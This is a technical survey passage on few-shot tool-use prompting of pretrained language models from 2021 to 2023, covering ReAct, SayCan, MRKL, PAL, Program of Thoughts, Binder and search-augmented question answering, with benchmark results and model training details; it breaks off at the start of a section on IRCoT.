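# Few-shot tool-use prompting of pretrained language models, 2021 to 2023

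## What does it mean to give a language model tools through its prompt?

Few-shot tool-use prompting gets a language model to use external tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or a robot, by putting worked examples of tool use in its input, without changing the model's weights. The model continues the pattern in the examples for a new task, and ordinary software finds the actions named in the model's output and carries them out. Researchers published most of the designs in 2022, when the largest language models could write fluent text and usable code but could not look anything up or run that code on their own.

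### Prediction, pretraining and tuning

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any run of tokens it gives a probability to each token that could come next. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, write the probability of a whole text W as a product:

p(W) = p(w₀) × p(w₁ | w₀) × p(w₂ | w₀, w₁) × …

Each factor is the probability of one token, or piece of text, given everything before it. To generate text, software picks a next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, and raising the temperature makes it pick less probable tokens more often. Software can also use the formula to compute the probability the model assigns to a finished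 sentence, without generating any text.

In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts a very large body of text or code well. A base model is a pretrained model that has not been trained further on instructions or human preferences. It continues documents, which is not quite the same as doing what someone asks. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, because both kinds of document exist. OpenAI, which built GPT-3, said it trained the model further because GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, while its users wanted it to perform tasks.

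One remedy is instruction tuning, in which developers train a base model further on instructions paired with good responses. For its InstructGPT models, OpenAI paid people to write demonstrations of the wanted behaviour and to rank several of the model's outputs, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results. A tuned model will often follow a request without examples, while a base model usually needs examples or other text that makes the wanted answer the likely continuation.

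### Examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting places a few worked examples, or exemplars, before the new case. If the input contains three English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English sentence, the model will most likely continue with a French translation of the fourth. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI made the method widely known in 2020 with their paper on GPT-3. The method takes almost no work to set up, and it affects the model's output only while the examples remain in the input.

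Chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced in January 2022, adds intermediate reasoning before the answer in each exemplar. For example, one prompt in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) includes the question of whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first. The exemplar gives the two founding years, 1844 and 1989, and compares them before naming the older magazine. The model writes similar reasoning for the new question, and its answer depends on that reasoning because the reasoning is part of the preceding text. Maxwell Nye and colleagues had tried a similar method, called scratchpads, in 2021, but they fine-tuned a model on the intermediate steps.

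Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, samples many chains of thought for the same question and takes the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. The hope is that sound reasoning tends to lead to the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. The method needs a temperature above 0, since otherwise every sample would be identical.

Yao and colleagues ran all three kinds of prompt on PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, using 21 samples at temperature 0.7 for the majority vote. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, direct answers matched the reference answer exactly 28.7% of the time, chain of thought 29.4% and the vote 33.4%. On FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against Wikipedia, the accuracies were 57.1%, 56.3% and 60.4%. Written reasoning made little difference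 by itself, and the vote scored about four points higher than a single chain of thought but took 21 times as many samples. Both tests depend heavily on facts, and neither method gives the model new ones, so more reasoning will not correct, for example, a wrong founding year for a magazine that the model learned in pretraining.

### The tool-use loop

Tools supply what the model lacks. The model still only produces text, and a small program around it, called the tool-use loop, runs the tool calls in that text.

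A person first writes the exemplars, each a complete record of a solved task in a fixed action format, such as the word "search" followed by a term in square brackets. A program puts the new task after the exemplars and samples from the model until a stop string appears, such as a line break or the word that introduces a tool's output. It then parses the new text for an action, runs the matching function and appends the result to the prompt as an observation, so the model's next continuation depends on that result. The program repeats this process until the model writes a finish action or the number of steps reaches a limit.

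```
prompt = exemplars + new_task
repeat up to step_limit times:
    text = sample(model, prompt, stop="Observation:")
    prompt = prompt + text
    action, argument = parse(text)
    if action == "finish":
        return argument
    if action in tools:
        result = tools[action](argument)
    else:
        result = "Unknown action."
    prompt = prompt + "Observation: " + result
return "no answer"
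```

The following trace and the lighthouses in it are invented. The trace uses the three actions that Yao and colleagues gave their models for Wikipedia: search opens a page, lookup finds a string on that page, and finish submits an answer.

```
INVENTED EXAMPLE
Task: Which is taller, the Varn lighthouse or the Ostrel lighthouse?
Thought: I need both heights. I will start with Varn.
Action: search[Varn lighthouse]
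Observation: The Varn lighthouse stands on the north coast of
  the island. Masons completed it in 1871.
Thought: There is no height here. I will look further down the page.
Action: lookup[metres]
Observation: The tower is 31 metres tall.
Thought: Now I need the height of the Ostrel lighthouse.
Action: search[Ostrel lighthouse]
Observation: The Ostrel lighthouse is a 27-metre tower of white brick.
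Thought: 31 is more than 27, so the answer is Varn.
Action: finish[the Varn lighthouse]
```

The program sampled from the model four times here, once for each thought and the action under it, and the tool supplied the observations. The program uses the stop string to cut off each sample before the model writes an observation. Without it, the model would continue the pattern in the exemplars and write its own observation after the action, with a plausible height for the tower that no page contains.

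A thought triggers nothing in the outside world. Yao and colleagues represent this by enlarging the set of possible actions A with the set of all language L, so that the model may produce a member of either at each step. A member of A changes the environment or returns information, while a member of L only lengthens the context and can affect only what the model writes afterwards. Some designs include thoughts and others don't, and a loop can work well without them.

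The step limit is there because models get stuck. Yao and colleagues report a frequent failure in which the model keeps repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. They allowed seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER because they found that more steps did not improve the results.

Giving a model tools this way takes little code. In Willison's *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*, the program looks up each action name in a dictionary of known functions. If the name is missing, it raises an error. Otherwise it calls the function and sends the result back after the word "Observation". Whoever writes the dictionary decides what the system can do. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a model connected to the web or to physical equipment could take harmful actions, and they confined theirs to reading Wikipedia and using a research copy of a shopping site where no purchase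 is real.

### Three ways to get an action out of a model

In the loop above, the model generates text freely, and the program tries to parse an action from it. ReAct works this way. The argument of an action can be any text, which suits a search engine. But nothing forces the model to keep to the format, so it may name a tool that does not exist or wrap the action in a sentence that the parser cannot handle. Ahn and colleagues saw such problems when they tried to obtain robot instructions through exemplars alone.

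SayCan chooses a robot's actions by scoring a fixed list of options, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". The program places each description in turn after the prompt and computes how probable the model makes it. It combines this score with an estimate of whether the skill would succeed from where the robot is. The chosen description is added to the prompt, and the scoring repeats until "done" is chosen. Because the model generates no action text, every choice is one that the robot has a skill for, but the system can't choose an action outside the list. The program also has to score every option at every step, and it needs access to the model's probabilities, which a service that returns only finished text does not provide.

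The third way is to have the model write a program. In Code as Policies (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), the exemplars are instructions written as code comments, each followed by Python code that carries it out. The robot runs whatever code the model writes under a new comment. One sample can therefore contain a whole sequence of actions, including conditions and loops. For example, an instruction to move right until an apple comes into view becomes a loop that checks a detector on every pass, without calling the model again. Generation and scoring call the model for each new step. A program is faster and does exact arithmetic, but the model can't revise the plan between steps, and the software has to run code that nobody has read. Liang and colleagues first screen the code for import statements and a few other risky constructions.

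The categories can overlap. A program can call a function that prompts the model again, and the tools a model uses while generating text can include a calculator.

### Which models had which training

Only some of the tool-use results from this period came from pretrained models without further training, though accounts often describe all of them that way. It is hard to tell from the models' names which results these are.

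| Model | Developer | Training | Role in this work |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B | Google | Base model | Main model in SayCan and ReAct |
| code-davinci-002 (Codex) | OpenAI | Base model, pretraining on text and code | Code as Policies |
| GPT-3, original version (davinci) | OpenAI | Base model | Made few-shot prompting widely known |
| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | Instruction tuning on top of code-davinci-002 | Additional ReAct experiments |
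| FLAN-137B | Google | Instruction tuning | Comparison model in SayCan |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | Base model as first released | MRKL, which routes questions to tools |

Most of the confusion comes from two OpenAI models, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of withdrawn models, puts code-davinci-002 under "Base GPT models" with the original GPT-3, and text-davinci-002 under "InstructGPT models". OpenAI's index of models for researchers, which it later took down, described text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model based on code-davinci-002, which means that it was made by instruction tuning the earlier model. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page presents a separate model, davinci-002, as a replacement for the old GPT-3 base models, without training in instruction following.

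OpenAI gave text-davinci-002 a good deal of training in following instructions, but the method was unclear for some time. Many people assumed it was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce outputs that score well on a learned measure of human preference. The LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects that assumption. A commenter on the post, drawing on OpenAI's index, wrote that OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), a copy of OpenAI's model page from June 2023, also says the company used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told another commenter that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models, with very few from base models if any.

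The evidence for PaLM is less direct. Ahn and colleagues compare it with FLAN and describe only FLAN as fine-tuned for answering instructions. They suggest that PaLM's broader and better training data may explain why it still did better. Papers also use "base model" for whatever model a method is built on, so the phrase alone doesn't show whether a model was fine-tuned.

Several well-known results did use tuned models. ReAct's highest score on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, was a 78.4% success rate with text-davinci-002, compared with 70.9% with PaLM-540B. Yao and colleagues label the text-davinci-002 column "GPT-3" and cite the 2020 GPT-3 paper, though they name the exact model in the caption and suggest instruction tuning as a possible reason for its higher score. Outsiders could not use PaLM at the time, so the released code was the GPT-3 version, and anyone who repeated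 ReAct from that code was testing an instruction-tuned model. One of the SayCan systems ran on FLAN. OpenAI used human demonstrations and reinforcement learning to train WebGPT, a 2021 system that answered questions by operating a web browser, to browse.

Access is a different problem for the base-model results. OpenAI shut down code-davinci-002 on 23 March 2023. According to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, OpenAI announced the shutdown on the Monday of that week, and the loss of the model meant that hundreds of academic papers could no longer be independently checked. OpenAI's list gives a second shutdown date for the model, 4 January 2024.

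### How much fits in a prompt

A model can take in only so many tokens at once, and exemplars, task, thoughts and observations all draw on the same allowance. For OpenAI's models of the period the limits were:

- 2,049 tokens for the original GPT-3
- 4,097 for text-davinci-002
- 8,001 for code-davinci-002

Suppose an exemplar with its thoughts and observations takes 300 tokens. Six exemplars use 1,800, which leaves 249 tokens on the original GPT-3 for the new question and the thoughts, actions and observations that follow. The same prompt leaves more than 6,000 tokens on code-davinci-002. Because each observation stays in the prompt, a tool that returned whole web pages would have used up the remaining space within a step or two in most attempts. The search action in ReAct returns the first five sentences of a page.

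Yao and colleagues used six exemplars for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, and found that more did not help on those tasks. They expected harder tasks with many possible actions to need more demonstrations than the input can hold, which is one of their reasons for trying fine-tuning as well. Liang and colleagues got around this limit by dividing the work among several prompts. One prompt produces the main program, which can call functions that have their own prompts, such as one that finds which object "the left most block" refers to. Each prompt then has room for examples of its own narrow task.

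### From ingredients to designs

Work in 2021 mostly supplied components for later tool-use prompting. Codex showed that a model could write working programs from a description, and scratchpads showed the value of intermediate steps. WebGPT resembled later tool-using models in that it issued commands to a browser, but it learned to do this through expensive training on human data. Designs that relied on prompting instead appeared within a few months of one another, once chain-of-thought prompting and larger models were available.

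| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 paper on few-shot prompting |
| July 2021 | Codex paper |
| Late 2021 | Scratchpads; WebGPT |
| January 2022 | Chain-of-thought prompting |
| March 2022 | Self-consistency |
| April 2022 | PaLM; SayCan, by Ahn and colleagues |
| May 2022 | MRKL |
| September 2022 | Code as Policies, by Liang and colleagues |
| October 2022 | ReAct, by Yao and colleagues |
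| November 2022 | Program-aided language models, which write code to solve word problems |
| March 2023 | OpenAI shuts down code-davinci-002 |
| June 2023 | OpenAI announces function calling |

With function calling, a developer describes the available tools and the model returns a structured request to use one. OpenAI's model page from that month lists the new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as snapshots "with function calling data". Prompts for those models no longer needed exemplars to show the action format.

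## How did models hand calculation to other software?

Language models are bad at arithmetic once the numbers get long. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) cites OpenAI's figures for GPT-3. Given worked examples, the model added two-digit numbers correctly every time, but it got only 80.4% of three-digit sums right, 25.5% of four-digit sums and 9.3% of five-digit sums. A calculator gets them all right but can't read a question, so another part of the system has to find the numbers and the operation in loosely worded text and pass them on exactly.

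### A router and its experts

AI21 Labs, which built Jurassic-1, published MRKL (Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language) in May 2022. Karpas and colleagues wanted it to get around several weaknesses of large models. A pretrained model has no access to today's exchange rate or a company's client database, and it is unreliable at exact reasoning. Fine-tuning it for one task makes it less versatile, so a developer with many tasks ends up running many large models.

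A MRKL system consists of a set of modules, called experts, and a router. The experts can be neural networks, such as the general language model or a smaller specialised one, or ordinary software, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database query. The router is a neural network that sends each question to the expert that suits it best. That expert's output may be the final answer, or it may go to another expert if the question has several parts. A question that suits no other expert goes to the general language model. To add an expert, a developer retrains only the router, so the existing experts work as well as before.

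AI21 called its own version Jurassic-X. Karpas and colleagues wrote that a few partners were trying it and that other developers would get access later. The news site Calcalistech reported at the launch that AI21 offered it through its developer platform.

*MRKL Systems* contains no end-to-end test of the routing. Karpas and colleagues call the choice among modules an interesting challenge and leave it "for a separate discussion". All their accuracy figures are for one route, from a question to the calculator. They give no evidence on how often a router would pick the right tool out of a dozen or send a sum to the general model by mistake.

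### Getting exact arguments out of loose language

The router can forward a question unchanged to a neural expert, which accepts text, but for a calculator it must convert the question into an operation and its operands in a fixed form. The text may imply the operation without naming it, as "I dropped one ball" implies subtraction. Karpas and colleagues wanted this conversion to be reliable enough for a commercial product, at least for problems with one or two operations.

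AI21 trained this part of the MRKL system, although people often group MRKL with prompting methods. It used prompt tuning, in which developers place a few extra vectors in front of the input's token vectors and adjust them by gradient descent until the model gives the wanted output. The model's own weights stay frozen. Karpas and colleagues learned 10 such vectors, or prompt tokens, for J1-large, the 7-billion-parameter version of Jurassic-1. The vectors don't correspond to particular words, so people can't write them by hand, and finding them takes labelled examples and a training run. The examples came from templates that combined several wordings, the four basic operations, and numbers of one to nine digits, written in figures or in words.

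The trained interface did well where the model only had to copy. After training on 40 pairs of single-digit numbers, it scored 1.0 on addition at every length up to nine digits, because the calculator did the adding. It was weaker on forms of language missing from the training data. A version trained only on numbers in digits scored 0.156 on numbers in words, though training on words gave a score of 0.987 on digits. A version trained on single operations scored 0.01 on questions that combine addition and multiplication, such as the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8.

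In an appendix, Karpas and colleagues compare prompt tuning with a few-shot prompt, which requires no training and contains 10 examples from the same training sets. The scores below are for addition.

| Test | Few-shot prompt, 10 exemplars | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-digit numbers in figures | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Three-digit numbers in words | 0.93 | 1.0 |
| Six-digit numbers in words | 0.38 | 1.0 |
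| Nine-digit numbers in words | 0.0 | 0.98 |
| Unseen phrasing, "What is the sum of x and y?" | 0.78 | 1.0 |
| Unseen phrasing, "The sum of x and y is" | 0.22 | 0.993 |

Few-shot prompting and prompt tuning score the same on numbers written in digits, but few-shot prompting fails on long numbers written in words. The examples for that test were almost certainly in words too, since the prompt-tuned scores average 0.988, which matches the score Karpas and colleagues report elsewhere for training and testing on words. So the few-shot prompt apparently contained 10 examples of the conversion, and the model still got every nine-digit case wrong.

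In the phrasing tests, every training example had the form "How much is x plus y?". The lowest-scoring phrasing is the only one that isn't a question. A base model might well complete "The sum of 48 and 12 is" with a number instead of the expression the calculator needs. That would fit the low score, but it is only a guess because Karpas and colleagues don't print the few-shot outputs.

### Tool descriptions in place of a trained router

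Later in 2022, LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, used the name MRKL for a different design. The library includes an agent described at the top of its source code as an "attempt to implement MRKL systems". The developer gives each tool a name, a function and a short description, and the software assembles these into a prompt along with instructions on the output format. The language model, rather than a trained router, then chooses a tool by writing its name.

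According to *Agents*, a page of LangChain's documentation, the model chooses a tool "based solely on" the tool's description. LangChain (2022) added that wording on 22 November. The code will not run if any tool lacks a description. The prompt, which the monitoring company Arize reproduces, instructs the model to write a thought, the name of an action, the action's input and, at the end, a final answer. This is ReAct's format with instructions in place of exemplars, as the agent's internal name, "zero-shot-react-description", suggests. Without exemplars, the agent depends on the model's ability to follow written instructions, so the design suits instruction-tuned models better than base models.

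Adding a tool therefore takes a sentence instead of a training run, but getting exact arguments for the tool remains a problem. An early version of LangChain's code searches the output for the words "Action:" and "Action Input:", strips spaces and quotation marks from what follows, and passes it to the tool. If it can't find the pattern, it stops with an error. It does not check whether a calculator could evaluate the input. In the example in LangChain's *MRKL* notebook, which has a search engine, a calculator and a music database, the calculator and database tools handle this by calling the language model again to turn a request in words into an expression or a database query. The notebook uses a second prompt for this step, which Karpas and colleagues had insisted on training and testing separately for each module.

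LangChain has since marked the agent as deprecated, and LangChain's current reference lists it in a package called "classic".

### Letting the model write a program

In November 2022 two groups replaced the calculator with a Python interpreter. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) posted *PAL* (program-aided language models) shortly before Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) described nearly the same method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. Both groups obtained their main results with the base model code-davinci-002.

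A PAL exemplar contains only a question and a program. It omits the final answer, which chain-of-thought exemplars include, because the interpreter will compute the answer to the new question. The programs may contain comments in ordinary language, which Python ignores. For mathematics, Gao and colleagues found that comments added nothing as long as the variables had descriptive names.

One of their examples is about a bakery. It bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and then takes back 6 unsold loaves from a grocery shop. How many loaves does it have? The software places eight solved exemplars before this question, and the model continues with a program along these lines:

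```
loaves_baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
loaves_left = loaves_baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
print(loaves_left)
```

The interpreter computes 200 − 93 = 107, then 107 − 39 = 68, then 68 + 6 = 74, and prints 74. The model extracts the four numbers from the story and selects which to add and which to subtract, but it doesn't calculate the intermediate values.

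For comparison, Gao and colleagues show a chain of thought that ends in the wrong answer. It correctly adds the sales to get 132, then subtracts both the sales and the returned loaves, giving 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The minus sign before the 6 is wrong, although the arithmetic is correct. An interpreter would also have returned 62 if the program had contained that minus sign. Writing a program may make such mistakes less likely, but the interpreter can't detect them.

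Another of their examples, about a 5% discount on a bag, contains a real calculation error. The model correctly reasons that the buyer pays 95% of the price. With a price of $140, it gives the right answer, $133. With a price of $3,921,772.0722, it reasons in the same words but gives $3,730,654.0682, which is about $5,000 too much.

Chen and colleagues also let the programs call SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The model can then name an unknown quantity, write an equation and have the library solve it, so it can handle problems such as finding an interest rate from a cubic equation. Programs also help with repeated steps, because a loop can run a step 50 times in a few lines of code. A model that gets each addition right with probability 0.9 has only a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of getting 50 in a row right.

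When a question needed more than the number a program returned, Chen and colleagues prompted the model a second time. In one multiple-choice question, a program found that two trains meet 2.05 hours after 11 o'clock, and the model then turned this into a time of day and picked an option. Like Liang and colleagues, they blocked imports to guard against harmful code, such as a command to delete a directory.

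### What the programs gained on word problems

Both groups relied most on GSM8K, a test that Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021. Its questions are grade-school word problems, such as working out how much money someone has left after buying five bagels. The test set has 1,319 questions, and the score is the share answered with the right final number.

About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, which a large model can often handle unaided. Gao and colleagues therefore made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. All results in the table are from code-davinci-002 with one answer per question.

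| Method | Exemplars | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, Gao and colleagues | 8 | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| PAL | 8 | 72.0% | 61.2% |
| Chain of thought, Chen and colleagues | 4 to 8 | 63.1% | not tested |
| Chain of thought with calculator, Chen and colleagues | 4 to 8 | 65.4% | not tested |
| Program of Thoughts | 4 to 8 | 71.6% | 61.8% |

Chen and colleagues give a range of 4 to 8 exemplars for all their datasets, but their appendix prints nine for GSM8K. In two of the nine, a variable's name changes partway through. Those programs would crash if run, but the exemplars only have to show the model a pattern.

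On ordinary GSM8K, the gain from writing programs is moderate, at 6.4 points for PAL and 8.5 for Program of Thoughts. Gao and colleagues highlight a 15-point lead for PAL, but the comparison is with chain of thought on PaLM-540B, which scored 56.9%, so the figure reflects a change of model as well as method. With a majority vote over 40 samples per question, the gain shrinks to 2.4 points, with PAL at 80.4% and chain of thought on the same model at 78.0%. Voting probably removes many of the arithmetic errors that an interpreter would have prevented.

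The 38-point gap on GSM-Hard is much harder to explain away. Gao and colleagues compared 25 chains of thought for the original and enlarged versions of a question, and in 16 cases the reasoning was nearly identical. Using exemplars with large numbers raised the chain-of-thought score only from 23.3% to 23.8%. The text of *PAL* gives slightly different scores from its results table, 61.5% for PAL and 20.1% for chain of thought, but this hardly affects the comparison.

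The way Gao and colleagues made the test may favor PAL, however. Enlarging a number changes the right answer, and working out more than a thousand new answers by hand would have been a lot of work. So they took programs that PAL had written for the original questions, kept those that gave the right answer, and ran them again with the new number. All but 50 of the reference answers come from PAL in this way. A program can reach the right original answer through faulty reasoning, and the enlarged question would then have a wrong reference answer that PAL is more likely than other methods to match. Gao and colleagues checked 25 of the programs and found all of them correct, which makes a large distortion unlikely.

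Some of the new questions also describe impossible situations. In one, a bumper-car rink has 75 cars, of which more than nine million are red, and the model's chain of thought ends with an answer of about minus 56 million yellow cars. An interpreter is as accurate with seven digits as with one, so PAL's drop of 11 points must come from the programs the model wrote or from the reference answers.

To separate the benefit of the interpreter from the benefit of writing code, Gao and colleagues asked the model to write the program and then state the answer itself, without running anything. Accuracy fell to 23.2%, close to the 19.7% for answers with no reasoning. They conclude that the interpreter matters most. But a PAL program contains no intermediate results. A line such as "money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost" doesn't include the product, 15, so the model has to do the whole calculation at once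 when it states the answer, while a chain of thought does it in stages. The test therefore shows that the model can't run its own programs, but not that exact arithmetic accounts for PAL's lead over chain of thought.

Adding a calculator to chain of thought tests that more directly, and Chen and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by only 2.3 points. They attribute the small gain to the software that searches the reasoning for calculations to correct, which misses many. Later comparisons of few-shot tools often found no gain. On questions with small numbers, then, the program seems to help with more than calculation.

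PAL also outperformed chain of thought on tasks with almost no arithmetic. It scored 95.1% against 86.3% on questions about the colours and positions of objects in a row, and 96.7% against 73.0% on counting objects of a given kind. One question about a table of penguins involves deleting a penguin named Bernard. The chain of thought includes the deletion but still counts Bernard, whereas PAL's program removes him from a list and the interpreter then works from the updated list. Chen and colleagues found that on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, programs helped most with equations, repeated steps and combinatorics, and made little difference on plain arithmetic.

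The advantage initially persisted in the next generation of models. Chen and colleagues later ran both methods on GPT-4, which scored 92.0% on GSM8K with chain of thought and 97.2% with programs. Scores that high left little room to compare methods on GSM8K. Researchers have continued to use the technique. In *RM-PoT* (2025), a model reformulates a mathematical problem before writing Python to solve it.

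### Questions about tables

PAL works only when everything in the question can be expressed in code, and questions about tables often include parts that can't be. Suppose a table lists shirts with their sales and countries of manufacture, and the question is which shirt made in North America sold best. SQL, the standard language for database queries, can sort the shirts by sales, but it can't determine from the table which countries are in North America.

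In *Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) let the model call itself for such parts. In their system, Binder, code-davinci-002 writes an SQL or Python program that may contain small questions in ordinary language. When the program runs, the software sends each question and the relevant column to the same model, then adds the answers as a new column. Here the model would answer yes or no for each country, and SQL would do the rest.

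Cheng and colleagues used 14 exemplars, sampled 20 programs per question and took a majority vote over the results. On WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, Binder scored 64.6%, compared with 63.3% for the best earlier system, which was fine-tuned for the task. Binder's underlying model scored 61.1% when it wrote plain SQL and 48.7% when it answered directly. On the questions that SQL alone can't express, Binder scored 41.3%, which was 10 points above plain SQL but one point above direct answers, at 40.3%. Most of its advantage over direct answers came from questions that plain SQL could handle.

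### Why did extraction fail in MRKL and work in PAL?

Both systems needed a model to turn a question in words into exact input for other software, and both groups tried prompting the model with a handful of examples. Karpas and colleagues abandoned few-shot prompting because they found it too unreliable, while Gao and colleagues used it to get the best results at the time. The two models differed in size, pretraining and target language.

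J1-large has 7 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues list code-davinci-002 at 175 billion. They also tried their prompts on four open models of 7 to 16 billion parameters, which scored between 8.2% and 12.7% on GSM8K. Several of these were code models, so pretraining on code is not enough to score well at that size. But GSM8K also requires the model to work out which steps to take, so a low score doesn't show that the model failed at extraction. Chen and colleagues suspect these models had too little pretraining and too few parameters.

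Size isn't enough either. Gao and colleagues report that PaLM's developers had already prompted it to write Python for GSM8K, and that it scored lower than with chain of thought, even though PaLM-540B was about three times the size of code-davinci-002. This suggests that skill at code matters. Gao and colleagues' runs on instruction-tuned models support this, since programs helped there only once a model could write code well. The PaLM team used its own prompts, though, so the exemplars may partly explain the lower score.

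The same model's accuracy can depend heavily on the form of the language it writes in. Gao and colleagues had code-davinci-002 write each GSM8K solution as a single expression, such as 5 + 2 + 2, instead of a program. This is roughly what a calculator accepts, and accuracy fell from 72.0% to 47.8%. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test and got 45.8%. In both studies, replacing the programs' descriptive variable names with single letters lowered accuracy by 11 to 13 points.

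This can't explain much of the failure in MRKL, however, because the few-shot prompt broke down on single additions, which have no intermediate steps to write out and hardly need named variables. A program could perhaps have built a long number from its parts, writing 412,605 as 412 × 1000 + 605, but neither group tried this.

The exemplars differed too. Gao and colleagues' eight exemplars each have a different story, and some of the numbers are spelled out, such as "nine" and "five". In the phrasing test for MRKL, all 10 exemplars used the same sentence with different numbers, which did little to prepare the model for other wording.

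PAL was never tested on the task that few-shot prompting failed. The large numbers in GSM-Hard are in figures, which the model only has to copy, and Karpas and colleagues' few-shot prompt also scored 1.0 on nine-digit numbers in figures. The two groups also set different standards. An accuracy of 72% was a record on GSM8K, but it would have been a failure for AI21, which wanted near-perfect extraction from simple sentences.

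Code-davinci-002 still made mistakes in extracting values. Chen and colleagues examined 198 wrong answers to questions about financial reports. In 47% the program had the right logic but the wrong values, in 33% the logic was wrong, and in 15% both were.

Model size and code pretraining are the most likely reasons for the difference, but the published results can't separate their effects. Separating them would require running MRKL's number-word test on code-davinci-002 or PAL's exemplars on J1-large, and neither group did so. OpenAI has since withdrawn code-davinci-002, so outsiders can no longer run the first comparison.

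## How did prompted models look up facts?

Researchers connected models to a search engine or to Wikipedia to answer questions about subjects such as films, battles or roller coasters. A Python interpreter can do a model's calculations, but it doesn't supply facts about the world. Choosing what to search for was the hard part, because the right search often depends on the result of an earlier one.

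*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity comes from. Searching with the question's words finds a page about the ride that doesn't mention the country. The reader has to work out that Mack Rides built it, then search for that company, which is German. Researchers call this a multi-hop question, while a single-hop question needs only one fact. Four designs from 2022 handled multi-hop questions in different ways.

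### One search before the model starts

The earliest of the four is *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues, March 2022). It used Gopher, a base model from DeepMind with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contains 15 exemplars, each with a paragraph of evidence, a question and an answer, in that order. For a new question, software finds a paragraph without using the model and places it before the question. The model then writes the answer.

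The software sent the question to Google word for word and downloaded the top 20 pages. The average page had 2,056 words, and the language model Gopher could take in only 2,048 tokens, so whole pages would not fit. The software cut the pages into six-sentence paragraphs and ranked them by how many words they shared with the question, giving rare words more weight. It then prompted the model separately with each of the 50 best paragraphs, sampled four answers from each, and selected one of the 200 answers.

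In the simplest version, the software selects the answer that the model rates most probable. With this rule, exact match on HotpotQA rose from 21.2% without search to 26.3%. A more elaborate rule, which also considers factors such as the probability of the question given the paragraph and the answer, raised the score to 30.3%. Lazaridou and colleagues tuned the weights in that rule on a tenth of the data, so the higher score depended on more data than the 15 exemplars.

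Search helped more on Natural Questions, a set of single-hop questions, where the same two rules raised the score from 25.8% to 32.7% and 38.4%. This is probably because the searches worked better. The right answer appeared in the 50 paragraphs for 85.0% of Natural Questions but only 55.5% of HotpotQA questions. When Lazaridou and colleagues gave Gopher the correct paragraphs from the HotpotQA dataset, it scored 54.8%, about twice its score with Google's results and the simple rule. Finding the evidence was therefore a large part of the problem, although the model still missed 45% of the answers when given these paragraphs.

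The design had two other benefits. A 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher with search scored higher on both datasets than the 280-billion-parameter version without it. Search also gave the model access to information about recent events. Gopher's training data ended in November 2020, and on 80 questions about facts from 2021 or later, search raised exact match from 15.8% to 22.4%. This was below the 28.1% the system scored on the full set of dated questions. Lazaridou and colleagues think the model's older knowledge may conflict with the newer text.

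For multi-hop questions, one paper proposed splitting a complex query into simpler ones and noted that nobody had yet done this by prompting a large model.

### Splitting the question

Ofir Press and colleagues did so in October 2022 with a method called Self-Ask. They had found that models in the GPT-3 family often failed two-hop questions even when they could answer each half separately, and they called this the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines it formally. Let x be the thing the question mentions, f(x) the result of the first step and g(f(x)) the final answer. The gap is the proportion of examples where a model gets both x → f(x) and f(x) → g(f(x)) right but x → g(f(x)) wrong. In the roller coaster question, x is Lost Gravity, f(x) is Mack Rides and g(f(x)) is Germany. The 2025 paper also finds the gap in newer models, on a wider range of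 tasks.

A model that can answer both halves of a question but not the whole may do better if it writes the halves out. A Self-Ask prompt gets the model to break a question into sub-questions, and the software answers each one by calling Google Search. For the Lost Gravity question, the sub-questions would be who built the ride and where that company is based. Each is a single-hop question, which suits a search engine much better than the original.

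Press and colleagues used the instruction-tuned model text-davinci-002. According to Khot and colleagues, Self-Ask scored 40.1% exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia, and 15.2% on the two-hop questions in MuSiQue, a harder set. Those scores alone don't separate the effect of searching from the effect of splitting the question.

### A search after every sentence

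Khot and colleagues published IRCoT (interleaved retrieval guided by chain of thought) in December 2022. The model writes an ordinary chain of thought without issuing search commands. After each sentence, the software uses it as a search query and adds the retrieved paragraphs to the prompt.

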